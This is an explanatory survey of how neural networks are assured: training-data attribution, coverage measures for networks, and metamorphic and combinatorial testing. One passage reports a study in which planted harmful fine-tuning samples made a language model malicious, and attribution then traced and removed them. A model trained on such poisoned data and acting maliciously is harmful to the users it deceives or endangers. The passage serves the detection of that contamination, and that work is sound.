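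Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the sample's loss, which lists how that loss would change with each weight. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and it measures how firmly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives the estimated shift in the weights, and the gradient ∇φ converts that shift into a change in φ.

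A model with a single weight shows how well this works. Fitting y = wx by least squares to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) gives w = 23/14, or 1.643. Without the third point, w falls to 1 because the other two lie on y = x, so the true change is −0.643. The estimate uses the loss ½(wx − y)² for each point. At the third point, the gradient of this loss is (3 × 1.643 − 6) × 3 = −3.214, and H is the sum of the squared x values, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. With φ equal to w, the influence estimate is −3.214/14 = −0.230, little more than a third of the true change.

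| Point removed | True change in w | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | +0.049 | +0.046 |
| (2,2) | +0.257 | +0.184 |
| (3,6) | −0.643 | −0.230 |

The error comes from H. Without the third point the sum of squares is only 5, and −3.214/5 gives exactly −0.643, but the estimate still divides by 14. The estimate ranks the points correctly but makes the third appear 1.25 times as influential as the second, when the true ratio is 2.5. The approximation is good for a point with little influence but poor for the most influential one. In a large dataset most samples have only a small effect, so this error tends to shrink, although it can return when engineers remove a large group of samples together.

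In most applications φ is the loss on one test sample, so the formula estimates which training samples helped or harmed that prediction. To trace a feature, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the test loss with the feature's activation:

φ = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x)

The a's are again the outputs of a layer, now for a chosen input x, and the v's are the components of the direction that a probe has found. If the feature is a single neuron, that neuron's v is 1 and the others are 0. Only ∇φ changes in the influence formula. If the feature in the one-weight model is its output at x = 2, then φ is 2w and ∇φ is 2. The formula estimates that removing the third point changes φ by 2 × (−0.230), or −0.46, while the true change is −1.29.

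Even ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has over 100 trillion entries and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Bacha and George (2025) explain in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* that developers often stop training early, and that the loss may then curve downwards in some directions, which makes the inverse of the Hessian unreliable. Researchers usually add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which makes the calculation stable but also changes the answer.

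Two later methods reduced the computation needed for attribution. TracIn (2020) leaves out the Hessian. It compares the gradients of a training sample and a test sample at several snapshots saved during training, and adds up how closely they agree. TRAK (2023) compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers with a random projection, so the corresponding matrix is small enough to invert. It then combines the results from several separately trained networks.

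### Do a few images account for a feature?

If a feature depended on a few dozen images, an assessor could look at all of them. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether features depend on so few images in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted probes for two concepts, snakes and transitions from a finely detailed area to a smooth one. They then used TRAK and 20 trained networks to score every training image by its importance to the probe's outputs.

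The top images looked sensible. For the snake concept, whole snakes scored highest in the deeper layers, and textures common on snakes scored highest in an earlier layer. For the other concept, the top images included pomegranate seeds on a flat background and the stitching on a baseball. Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change, even with 10,000 images removed, about 8% of the training set. They conclude that networks learn a concept from many examples and don't depend on a few special ones.

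This is plausible, but TRAK may instead have picked the wrong images. Removing irrelevant images would also leave the probes unchanged, and the experiment does not separate the two possibilities. The probes for the transition concept also had only 20 validation images, so a change in accuracy smaller than five percentage points would not have shown up. In addition, the researchers fitted every new probe on the original concept images, including any that they had removed from the networks' training. A probe could therefore still score well on a network trained on fewer snake images, if that network had learned scales and curves from other images.

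The gorilla experiment gave a similar result. Nolting and colleagues split the sex probe's score into contributions from individual training photographs. Blackbacks, maturing males that are hard to tell from females, were four times as common among the most influential photographs as in the training data. This makes sense, because borderline cases help determine where the probe separates males from females. But when the researchers removed all photographs of one gorilla at a time and refitted the probe, its score on new gorillas never changed by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing some of the influential gorillas improved the score.

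They refitted only the probe, so these figures describe the samples behind the probe's direction rather than those behind the network's own feature. Many of the samples behind the network's feature were not gorilla photographs, because the gorilla network was built from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. DINOv3 already separated the sexes about as well before it was trained on gorillas, and the extra training mostly rearranged the information in the last layers. A complete trace would therefore have to include DINOv3's training data. Developers of safety-critical systems face the same problem whenever they start from a network someone else trained, as is common in computer vision.

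### Which part of an image mattered?

Even if we know that a street photograph influenced a feature, we may not know whether the network learned from the pedestrian, the bus stop, the shadows or perhaps a watermark. Bacha and George try to identify the pixels responsible. They score each training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the test image. The score is high when a training step on one image would also help with the other. They then calculate how the score would change with each pixel of the training image and draw the result as a heat map.

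The method was tested on a network trained to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep. The network came to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. A conventional heat map for one of these errors didn't reveal the cause; it highlighted the sheep, since the test image had no red square. The most influential training images did have the square, and their heat maps highlighted it. If a pedestrian detector had learned to associate pedestrians with a watermark, this kind of method might find the training images responsible.

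The numerical evidence is more modest. For 1,000 pairs of images, Bacha and George kept only the most influential fifth of one picture's pixels, greyed out the rest, trained a network on the result for one additional step, and measured the loss on the paired test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random fifth instead. When they kept 70% of the pixels, the influential and random selections no longer gave clearly different results. The network had not previously trained on the greyed-out pictures, so the test measures the effect of adding a picture for one step, which could be quite different from the effect of removing a training image from the start.

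The training images ranked as most influential can also match the output in the wrong respect. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, showed this with an image generator trained on blue circles, red circles and blue triangles. The generator could produce a red triangle, although there were none in its training data. The red can only have come from the red circles, but the top ten images from two existing attribution methods were all blue triangles, because these methods compared whole images. Concept-TRAK replaces the test loss with a measure of how strongly one chosen concept is present. For colour, 90% of its top-ten images were red, and for shape, 80% were triangles. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, it scored 97% on combinations of attributes missing from the training data, compared with 67% for the best existing method. On combinations that were present,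 the existing method did slightly better, with 96% against 92%.

This ability is valuable because a detector in traffic will constantly encounter new combinations of familiar things. However, Park and colleagues counted a result as correct if the image contained the concept, whether or not removing that image from the training data would have changed the generator, so an ordinary image search for "red" would get a perfect score.

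### Does removing the samples change the feature?

Kowal and colleagues did retrain, but with language models rather than detectors. They used four small datasets in which half the samples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken arithmetic or warped opinions. Training on such material can make a language model malicious even on unrelated questions. The team found a direction in the model for this "evil" trait, ranked the training samples by their estimated influence on it, removed the highest-ranked samples and trained again. Another language model then scored the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

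Removing the top-ranked samples substantially lowered the score for all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on all the insecure-code samples scored only about 1. Models trained on just the most influential samples scored around ten times as high, so the ranking had evidently found samples that affected the score.

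It is not entirely clear why this worked when Konz and colleagues saw no effect. Kowal and colleagues gave an already capable model one brief round of additional training and had deliberately planted the harmful samples. Konz and colleagues trained networks from scratch on photographs that were nearly all useful. Attribution may be easier when a distinct group of samples pushes the model in an unusual direction. If so, it would be more useful for finding contamination than for explaining an ordinary feature such as "pedestrian".

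Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut that uses no gradients and only measures how strongly each sample activates the evil direction. It took 57 seconds on 1,000 samples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. Training on only the 5% of a real conversation dataset that the shortcut ranked safest produced a model as capable as one trained on all of it, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. The shortcut sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes. A wrong sum does not resemble evil text, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model more evil, so a method that only checks for resemblance can miss it.

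### How stable are the rankings?

The third point in the one-weight example has the largest gradient because it lies furthest from the line. Something similar happens in deep networks. When Bacha and George tried influence functions on their photographs, the highest-scoring images were often mislabelled or unusual, a weakness earlier researchers had also reported. Finding such images may be useful in itself, but they do not explain a particular prediction. The cosine score partly avoids this problem by ignoring the length of the gradients, but it no longer estimates the size of any effect.

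Rankings also depend heavily on technical choices. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, a generator had learned a new object from a few example images, and the task was to find those examples among 100,000 others. Plain TRAK put 4% of them in its top ten. Changing the two loss functions, removing random noise from the calculation and rescaling the gradients raised the figure to 95.5%. A careful engineer using the older settings would therefore have produced a ranked list that was almost entirely wrong, and nothing in the list would have shown it. Park and colleagues could tell only because they knew in advance which images were the correct ones.

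The methods also don't agree well. In Kowal and colleagues' experiments, scores from ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets. Some disagreement is natural, because ordinary influence functions estimate a training sample's effect on a particular answer, while Concept Influence estimates its effect on a general trait. An assessor would still need to know which effect the developer had estimated, and why.

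### What an assessor could use

A ranked list of influential samples is a statistical estimate of cause, and even a perfect estimate would not provide the justification that a trace is meant to supply. Bacha and George's network mistook a sheep for a dog partly because of a training image of a dalmatian, even though the image was correctly labelled and belonged in the dataset. The top-ranked samples may also have had little effect, and there is no agreed score above which a sample counts as the source of a feature.

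Attribution is more useful for deciding what to inspect. A reviewer cannot look through a million training images but can look at the 200 that seem most responsible for a suspicious feature. In the gorilla study, heat maps for females with young often highlighted the infant, which suggests that the network partly identifies a female by the baby she is nursing. A primatologist can judge whether that is acceptable. The estimates need not be very accurate for this purpose, because the reviewer checks each image and a false lead only wastes time. But finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that there is no problem.

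Retraining the network without the suspected samples gives developers firmer evidence than an attribution estimate alone. For example, if attribution suggests that 500 watermarked images are behind an unwanted feature, developers can remove those images, retrain and measure whether the feature has gone. They should also remove 500 random images in a separate run to find out how much the feature varies anyway. The assessor can then rely on the measured difference instead of trusting the attribution method. However, the retrained network is a new product with different weights, so the developers have to repeat the tests they had already done on the old one.

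## Why do code coverage measures say little about a network?

Developers have to test a network again whenever they retrain it, and they need a way to judge whether the tests were thorough. Structural coverage helps them judge this for hand-written code. They can measure it the same way for the code that runs a network, but the result is almost always 100%.

### One test runs all the code

The code for a typical layer is a few lines long, whatever the network has learned:

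```
for each neuron j:
    sum := bias[j]
    for each input i:
        sum := sum + weight[j, i] * x[i]
    output[j] := max(0, sum)
```

Every image passes through the same lines of code in the same order, and only the numbers differ. The loops run a fixed number of times, and processors usually compute the maximum of zero and a neuron's sum in one instruction, without a branch. Even if a programmer writes this step as a branch, one photograph normally follows both branches, because some neurons in a large network have positive sums and others have negative ones. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, including photograph classifiers, steering networks for cars and malware detectors. Ten random inputs ran every line of code in all 15 networks, and for most of the networks a single input was enough.

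A very small network shows why this matters. It has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 1)

Both sums, h₁ = x₁ + 1 and h₂ = x₂ + 1, lie between 1 and 2 for every input, so any single test runs all the code and activates both neurons. Suppose the output should be x₁ + x₂, which the last layer can compute as h₁ + h₂ − 2. If training produces h₁ − h₂ instead, the output is x₁ − x₂. The wrong network still gives the correct answer of 0.5 for the input (0.5, 0), so it passes that test with full coverage. It fails on (0.5, 0.5), where it gives 0 instead of 1.

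Structural coverage is also weak on ordinary code that is mostly arithmetic. It works for a braking rule because the rule's behaviour depends on the decisions in its code, and MC/DC checks that each condition can change the outcome. The weights determine nearly all of a network's behaviour, but coverage tools treat them as data.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

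NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. The vertical bars mean "the number of". The measure rests on the idea that each neuron has learned its own rule, so a neuron that stays inactive represents an untested rule. Some evidence supports this. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

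Neuron coverage does not always reach 100% with the first test. With the threshold t at 0.75, ten random photographs activated between 0.3% and 1.5% of the neurons in three image classifiers. In the two-neuron example, however, one test gives 100% neuron coverage at any threshold below 1, and the wrong network still passes.

Neuron coverage is meant to reveal mistakes on unusual inputs. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that has one neuron for noses and another for redness, and mistakes a clown for a car. Random tests would seldom include a clown. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons even if no test included a clown.

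DeepGauge (2018) is a set of finer measures, which Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers. Testers first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, lowₙ and highₙ. For k-multisection coverage they divide this range into k equal sections and count how many of them the tests reach:

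KMNC(T) = Σₙ (sections of neuron n that T reaches) / (k · |N|)

If x₁ ran from 0 to 0.8 in the training data, h₁ ranged from 1.0 to 1.8. With k = 4, tests with x₁ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 reach three of the four sections of that range. This measure is meant to catch faults that appear only at certain strengths of a feature. It would help in the example, because covering every section of h₂ requires trying values of x₂ other than zero, and the tester would then see the wrong outputs.

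Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond the training range:

NBC(T) = (neurons that T pushes above highₙ + neurons that T pushes below lowₙ) / (2 · |N|)

A test with x₁ at 0.9 gives h₁ the value 1.9 and so covers its upper region. Covering such regions is meant to expose faults in behaviour that training hardly touched. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions. For many ReLU neurons the lowest training output is zero, and no test can cover the lower region because a ReLU cannot produce a negative number.

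### Pairs of neurons, surprise and spread

Also in 2018, Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. In their sign-sign version, two tests cover the pair (a, b) if neuron a is active for one test and inactive for the other, every other neuron in a's layer stays as it was, and neuron b changes too. Coverage is the share of such pairs that the tests cover:

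SS(T) = (pairs (a, b) that two tests in T cover) / (all pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers)

Other versions accept a large change in a neuron's output in place of a switch between active and inactive.

This is meant to expose a feature that wrongly influences a later one, or fails to influence it. The requirement behind the braking rule specifies whether "pedestrian" should change the outcome, but no requirement specifies whether one neuron should switch another on, so a tester who covers the pair can still check only the network's final output. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each also have a million pairs between them, and two natural photographs will hardly ever differ in exactly one neuron of a layer, so testers have to construct the inputs by optimisation. In the two-neuron example, neither neuron can become inactive, so sign-sign coverage stays at zero however many tests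 are run.

Surprise adequacy (2019), by Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo, compares each test with the training data. The neuron outputs that an input produces form a list of numbers, a(x), known as its activation trace. The distance-based version of the score is

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(p)‖ / ‖a(p) − a(q)‖

where p is the training sample with the closest trace among those of the class that the network chose for x, and q is the sample of any other class whose trace is closest to that of p. If a test image is 2 units from the nearest training pedestrian, and that pedestrian is 8 units from the nearest cyclist, the score is 0.25. A score well above 1 means that the image is far from anything of its supposed class, so the network may well have misjudged it. To turn the scores into coverage, testers choose an upper limit, divide the range from zero to that limit into equal buckets, and calculate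 the share of buckets that contain at least one test. A good test set, on this view, includes inputs at every degree of novelty.

NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, drops thresholds and buckets altogether. They objected that a threshold discards most of the information in a continuous output, and that neurons in a layer do not act independently. For a layer l with m neurons, NLC averages the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself:

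NLCₗ = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The total is the sum over all layers. A covariance measures how much two outputs vary together across the tests, so a high NLC means that outputs are widely spread and closely linked. Wider spread is supposed to mean that the tests exercise more of the network's behaviour, including rare patterns where faults may lie.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it even though a larger test set cannot have exercised less of the network. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that does not raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example,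 the value ends at 62.5 if the tests at +5 and −5 come first and at 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest NLC was up to 10.42% below the highest for the same images.

They also found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the other layers contributed little. Kim and Yoo helped create a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

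### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Test sets with high coverage often expose many errors, but this may have more to do with how people make them than with the coverage itself. According to Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2019 that such test sets worked largely because their generators searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network err. On natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate.

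Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated tests to increase neuron coverage, then checked how many errors the tests revealed, how natural the inputs were, and whether the network's outputs were spread evenly over the classes. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, raising coverage can make the inputs less natural and can even correlate negatively with finding faults.

Pei and colleagues had already reported some evidence of this. Their program changes an input until several networks with the same task disagree about it, and can also try to raise neuron coverage. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal raised coverage by a little over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found, for example from 871 to 776. They argue that the smaller collection was more diverse, but they measured diversity as the distance between each generated image and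 the image it started from. A larger distance shows that the program changed the images more, but not that the generated images differed more from one another.

Later studies controlled for the size of the test set, because adding almost any tests tends to raise coverage. Yan and colleagues (2024) compared test sets of equal size with different proportions of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the proportion of errors but barely responded to the number of classes in the test set. Measures based on neuron outputs did not rise with the proportion of errors, though two of them, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage, rose with the number of classes. So the measures seem to track different things, and none of these three tracked both errors and variety well.

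*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most carefully separates errors from mere novelty. It tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters. One of the researchers, Lei Ma, also led the work on DeepGauge, so the study did not come only from opponents of coverage. The researchers took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. Both copies had small changes, such as "Htow" for "How", but only one copy's changes made the model's answer wrong. If coverage detects errors, the copies that caused wrong answers should add much more coverage than the others.

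Adding erroneous texts raised coverage by about 0.3 percentage points more on average than adding harmless ones, across 33 combinations of measure, setting and type of model. In GPT-type models, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with the erroneous texts and by 21.6 with the harmless ones. Several differences were statistically significant, and one was fairly large. In the same models, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 4.1 points with the erroneous texts and by 1.9 with the harmless ones. But in general, a tester who saw coverage jump after adding new texts could not tell from the jump whether the texts contained any errors.

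The evidence for NLC has a different weakness. Yuan and colleagues judged coverage measures by whether they ranked test sets in an order fixed beforehand. They assumed, for instance, that 10,000 ordinary test images should score above a set based on 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Only NLC ranked the two sets that way. Kim and colleagues checked the assumption with 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberately inserted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the mutants and the altered images exposed 46. That difference is too small to show that the altered set is better, but it doesn't support the assumed order either, so NLC's agreement with that order is weak evidence in its favor.

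Kim and colleagues also point out that coverage differs from fault-finding even in ordinary software. A test that triggers a bug may run very little code, and a test set made up entirely of strange corner cases could find many faults but leave the normal cases untested. They would therefore not reject a measure just because erroneous inputs fail to raise it. This is fair, but a developer who wants to use coverage as evidence of safety still has to show some connection between coverage and faults.

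Most of the research has also focused on tasks far from safety-critical use. Of the 89 papers in the survey, 64 used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and nine used a dataset of driving video from the company Udacity.

### The case for using coverage anyway

Coverage can still be useful for generating tests, even if most of these criticisms are right. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a program randomly alters existing inputs, runs the network on them, and keeps those that raise coverage to alter further. A weak signal may be enough here, since it only has to guide a long search slightly better than chance.

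Ren and colleagues have some of the best evidence for this. Random changes to 1,000 texts produced 10,000 new texts, of which 1,589 were adversarial examples. Guidance by neuron coverage gave about the same number, 1,604, and boundary coverage gave 1,815. All three measures they tried, used together, gave 2,045, or 29% more than random changes, and took about 265 seconds of computing, which a developer would probably accept. The case is less clear for images, because the survey cites comparisons in which methods that follow the network's gradients to search directly for errors found more of them than coverage-guided methods did.

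Coverage can also help testers rank inputs. A car maker may have millions of unlabelled road images but money to label only a few thousand. One method picks the image that covers the most neurons or sections, then repeatedly picks the image that covers the most of what remains. Guo and colleagues report mixed results. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that ranking by distance-based surprise coverage found errors sooner than ranking by neuron-based coverage or by the network's own uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues (2022) had found that DeepGini, a simple score of that uncertainty, did better overall than coverage. DeepGini also takes less computation because it needs only the network's final outputs.

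A third use is to shrink a test set. DeepReduce looks for the smallest subset with the same neuron coverage as the full set, then adjusts it until the network's outputs are distributed much as they are on the full set. Testers have to be careful with such methods, because Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that earlier ones could overlook entire classes. A reduced set for a road-user detector might, for example, contain no cyclists.

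Finally, low coverage may be a sign of a narrow test set. Ren and colleagues found that a set of texts from two classes nearly always scored higher than an equally large set from one class. They also compared varied texts with slightly altered copies of a few texts, and the varied texts scored higher in 26 of 33 combinations for classification. This second comparison assumes that the varied texts should score higher. Kim and colleagues criticise this kind of assumption, since a network can respond quite differently to altered copies of the same text.

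Guo and colleagues add that many of the negative results concern the earliest measures. Newer measures, which focus on the neurons that matter most for a decision or on causal links between neurons, may turn out better. But the survey concludes that structural coverage correlates only weakly with the properties testers care about, and that it is still unclear whether it can become a basis for assuring quality.

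### Can a tester stop at 100%?

For Level A avionics code, testers using MC/DC have a definite point at which this part of their work is finished. The list of conditions is finite, new tests cannot undo earlier coverage, and the target does not depend on a number the tester picks.

Neuron coverage also has a finite list of items to cover, but the result depends heavily on the activation threshold. The table shows the average neuron coverage that Ren and colleagues measured for two language models on three sets of ordinary texts.

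| Model | Threshold | 2,500 texts, one class | 5,000 texts, one class | 5,000 texts, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.25 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT | 0.50 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BERT | 0.75 | 59.0% | 67.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 | 0.25 | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Llama-2 | 0.50 | 58.1% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-2 | 0.75 | 33.9% | 34.7% | 37.1% |

Measured coverage depends on the threshold, and the definition doesn't specify which threshold is right. At 0.25, a tester of BERT could report full coverage after 5,000 texts of a single class, without trying any of the other classes. A tester of Llama-2 using a threshold of 0.75 would have reached barely a third of full coverage. k-multisection coverage similarly depends on the number of sections, k. The two-class texts covered 98.9% of Llama-2's sections with k = 10 and 87.5% with k = 100.

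High coverage is also easy to produce artificially. Pei and colleagues started with between 6 and 35 inputs and generated others that reached 100% neuron coverage on all their networks in under four minutes. For the image networks, they had to exclude the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. The MNIST test set of 10,000 natural images covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three small digit classifiers. A developer could therefore reach full coverage in minutes with a good generator but might never reach it with real images alone.

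The other measures are no better as stopping rules. Sign-sign coverage and boundary coverage can include items that no input can reach. Surprise coverage depends on an upper limit and a number of buckets that the tester chooses. NLC has no maximum value at which to stop. Kim and colleagues suspect a conflict, because a tester can complete a measure only if it has a fixed list of things to cover, and drawing up such a list from continuous outputs seems to require the thresholds that Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

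Even with an agreed list, testers would still have to decide what to do about the gaps. Full coverage is often impractical for ordinary software too, but an engineer can check an uncovered condition there against its requirement. If neuron 4,117 has never exceeded 0.75, the engineer has no requirement to check. The neuron might respond to wheelchairs, in which case the test set has a serious gap, or to a pattern that never occurs on a road. So testers cannot yet use any of these measures to decide when to stop. The measures are more useful for choosing which input to try next, and for comparing test sets when the network and settings stay the same.

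## How can test cases for a network be designed, and who knows the right answers?

Testers of ordinary software usually begin with the requirements rather than coverage. They divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, test one or two inputs from each class, and add tests at the boundaries between classes. For the braking rule, a test at 2.0 seconds can stand in for one at 2.1, because the same comparison handles both. Tests at 3.9 and 4.0 seconds check the one place where the answer should change.

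A pedestrian detector also sorts its inputs into classes, but nobody chose the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and testers don't know where it is. They can't even assume that two nearly identical images fall on the same side of it. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, half of them with a weight of 0.01 and half with −0.01. Brightening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkening the others by the same amount would be barely noticeable to a person, but it would raise the neuron's sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only about 0.01, so random testing is unlikely to find a change that has such a large effect.

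The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is designed to make such changes. It shifts every pixel's value slightly in whichever direction makes a wrong answer more likely. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) applied a version that repeats this step to photographs of traffic signs, and their network mistook 25.82% of the altered photographs for stop signs.

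Sahu and Carlan also mention an attempt by Mani and colleagues (2019) to make the classical method work by applying it to a network's features instead of to pixels. Testers divide the space of feature values into parts and choose inputs near the middle and the edges of each part. However, these edges move whenever developers retrain the network, and no requirement specifies where they should be.

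### Labels and their errors

Whichever inputs testers choose, they also need a test oracle, a source of correct answers to check the network's outputs against. For photographs, this usually means labels drawn by people. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for networks, describes labelled training data as often very costly and slow to obtain. Test data need the same kind of labels.

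Even simple questions need a lot of checking. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected questions that are easy for people but that AI models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 315 families of closely related questions and asked four people to answer the lead question of each. Only 80.3% of these answers were right, and a reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to slips by the people answering. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families that too few people had solved, then audited the remaining 251 and removed 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, faulty variants or trouble with automatic grading. Testing a model on the unaudited questions would have meant counting some correct answers as failures.

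Some images have no correct answer until someone makes a rule. An image might show a person on a poster, a reflection in a shop window, or a hand sticking out from behind a van. Testers could decide to label everyone who is at least a fifth visible, but two careful people may still disagree about who meets that threshold.

Testers can avoid labels by comparing several networks and looking for disagreements, as Pei and colleagues did. This misses any mistake that all the networks share, and shared mistakes may be common. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models failed the same question in one family of spatial questions, although that question had passed the audit.

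### Comparing a network with itself

Metamorphic testing needs only one network and no labels. Testers start with a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the correct output changes when the input changes in a known way. They run the network on an image and on an altered copy, then check whether the two outputs fit the rule. For example, if they mirror a picture that is 640 pixels wide, a detection box that ran from pixel 100 to pixel 140 should now run from 500 to 540. If they add a light mist, the box should stay where it was.

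In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) used changes of this kind to test four AI models that answer questions about photographs. They started from 1,500 questions with known answers. For each question, they altered the photograph in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur or extra brightness, at four strengths) and the wording in another 20, for example by swapping letters. Combining every altered photograph with every altered wording gave 400 more tests, so each known answer served for 441 tests, including the original. Two people checked 300 of the altered wordings and agreed that all had kept their meaning.

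Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, failed with at least one combination of changes on 26–29% of the questions that they had answered correctly in the original and after each of the 40 single changes. One model correctly answered "Black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were present. Fewer than 0.6% of the combinations went wrong. About 90% of these failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran the same tests again, so most were not accidents of a particular run.

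Wan and Wang could tell that the changed answers were wrong because they knew the original answers. Without labels, a metamorphic relation checks consistency rather than correctness, so a detector that never reports anybody satisfies both the mirror rule and the mist rule. If a detector breaks a rule, the tester knows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which. A rule can also be wrong in some conditions. The mist rule holds while the pedestrian is still visible, but dense fog hides the pedestrian, so somebody has to decide how much fog the rule allows.

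Metamorphic testing is still worthwhile, because a model that answers one input correctly may fail on very similar inputs. The final version of Humanity's First Exam contains 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture, but they require the same skill and should be about equally hard. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. From the six tries, the researchers estimated that these five models would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row 85.8% of the time on average. Small differences between models on single tries also became large ones on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

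Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had exactly one question that caused failures. In the spatial family that 15 models failed, models got the difficult question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three questions together only 11 times. A tester who had picked one of the four questions at random would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

These figures do not apply directly to a pedestrian detector. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so everyday questions would produce fewer failures. About half of the shortfall on whole families came from models giving different answers to the same question on different tries, whereas a detector with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong every time, which could happen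 with a detector too. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

### Which combinations to test

Rain, darkness and a dirty lens may each be harmless alone but cause a failure together. But the number of combinations grows very quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with four possible values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per test, running them all would take about two years.

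Combinatorial testing makes a weaker demand, usually that every pair of values should appear together in at least one test. A set of tests that achieves this is called a covering array. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with four on/off settings, in which five tests do the work of 16. Applied to a detector, it could look like this:

| Test | Rain | Night | Dirty lens | Pedestrian partly hidden |
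|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

In any two columns, all four combinations of "yes" and "no" occur somewhere.

With ten four-valued conditions, there are 45 ways to choose two conditions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs. A single test covers 45 of them, so covering all 720 takes at least 720/45 = 16 tests. Sixteen would be enough only if every pair appeared exactly once, which is possible for up to five four-valued conditions but not for ten. Bounds in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) imply that ten conditions need at least 19 tests and that 24 are enough. Covering every combination of three values takes more tests, at least 64, because there are 7,680 combinations and each test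 covers 120.

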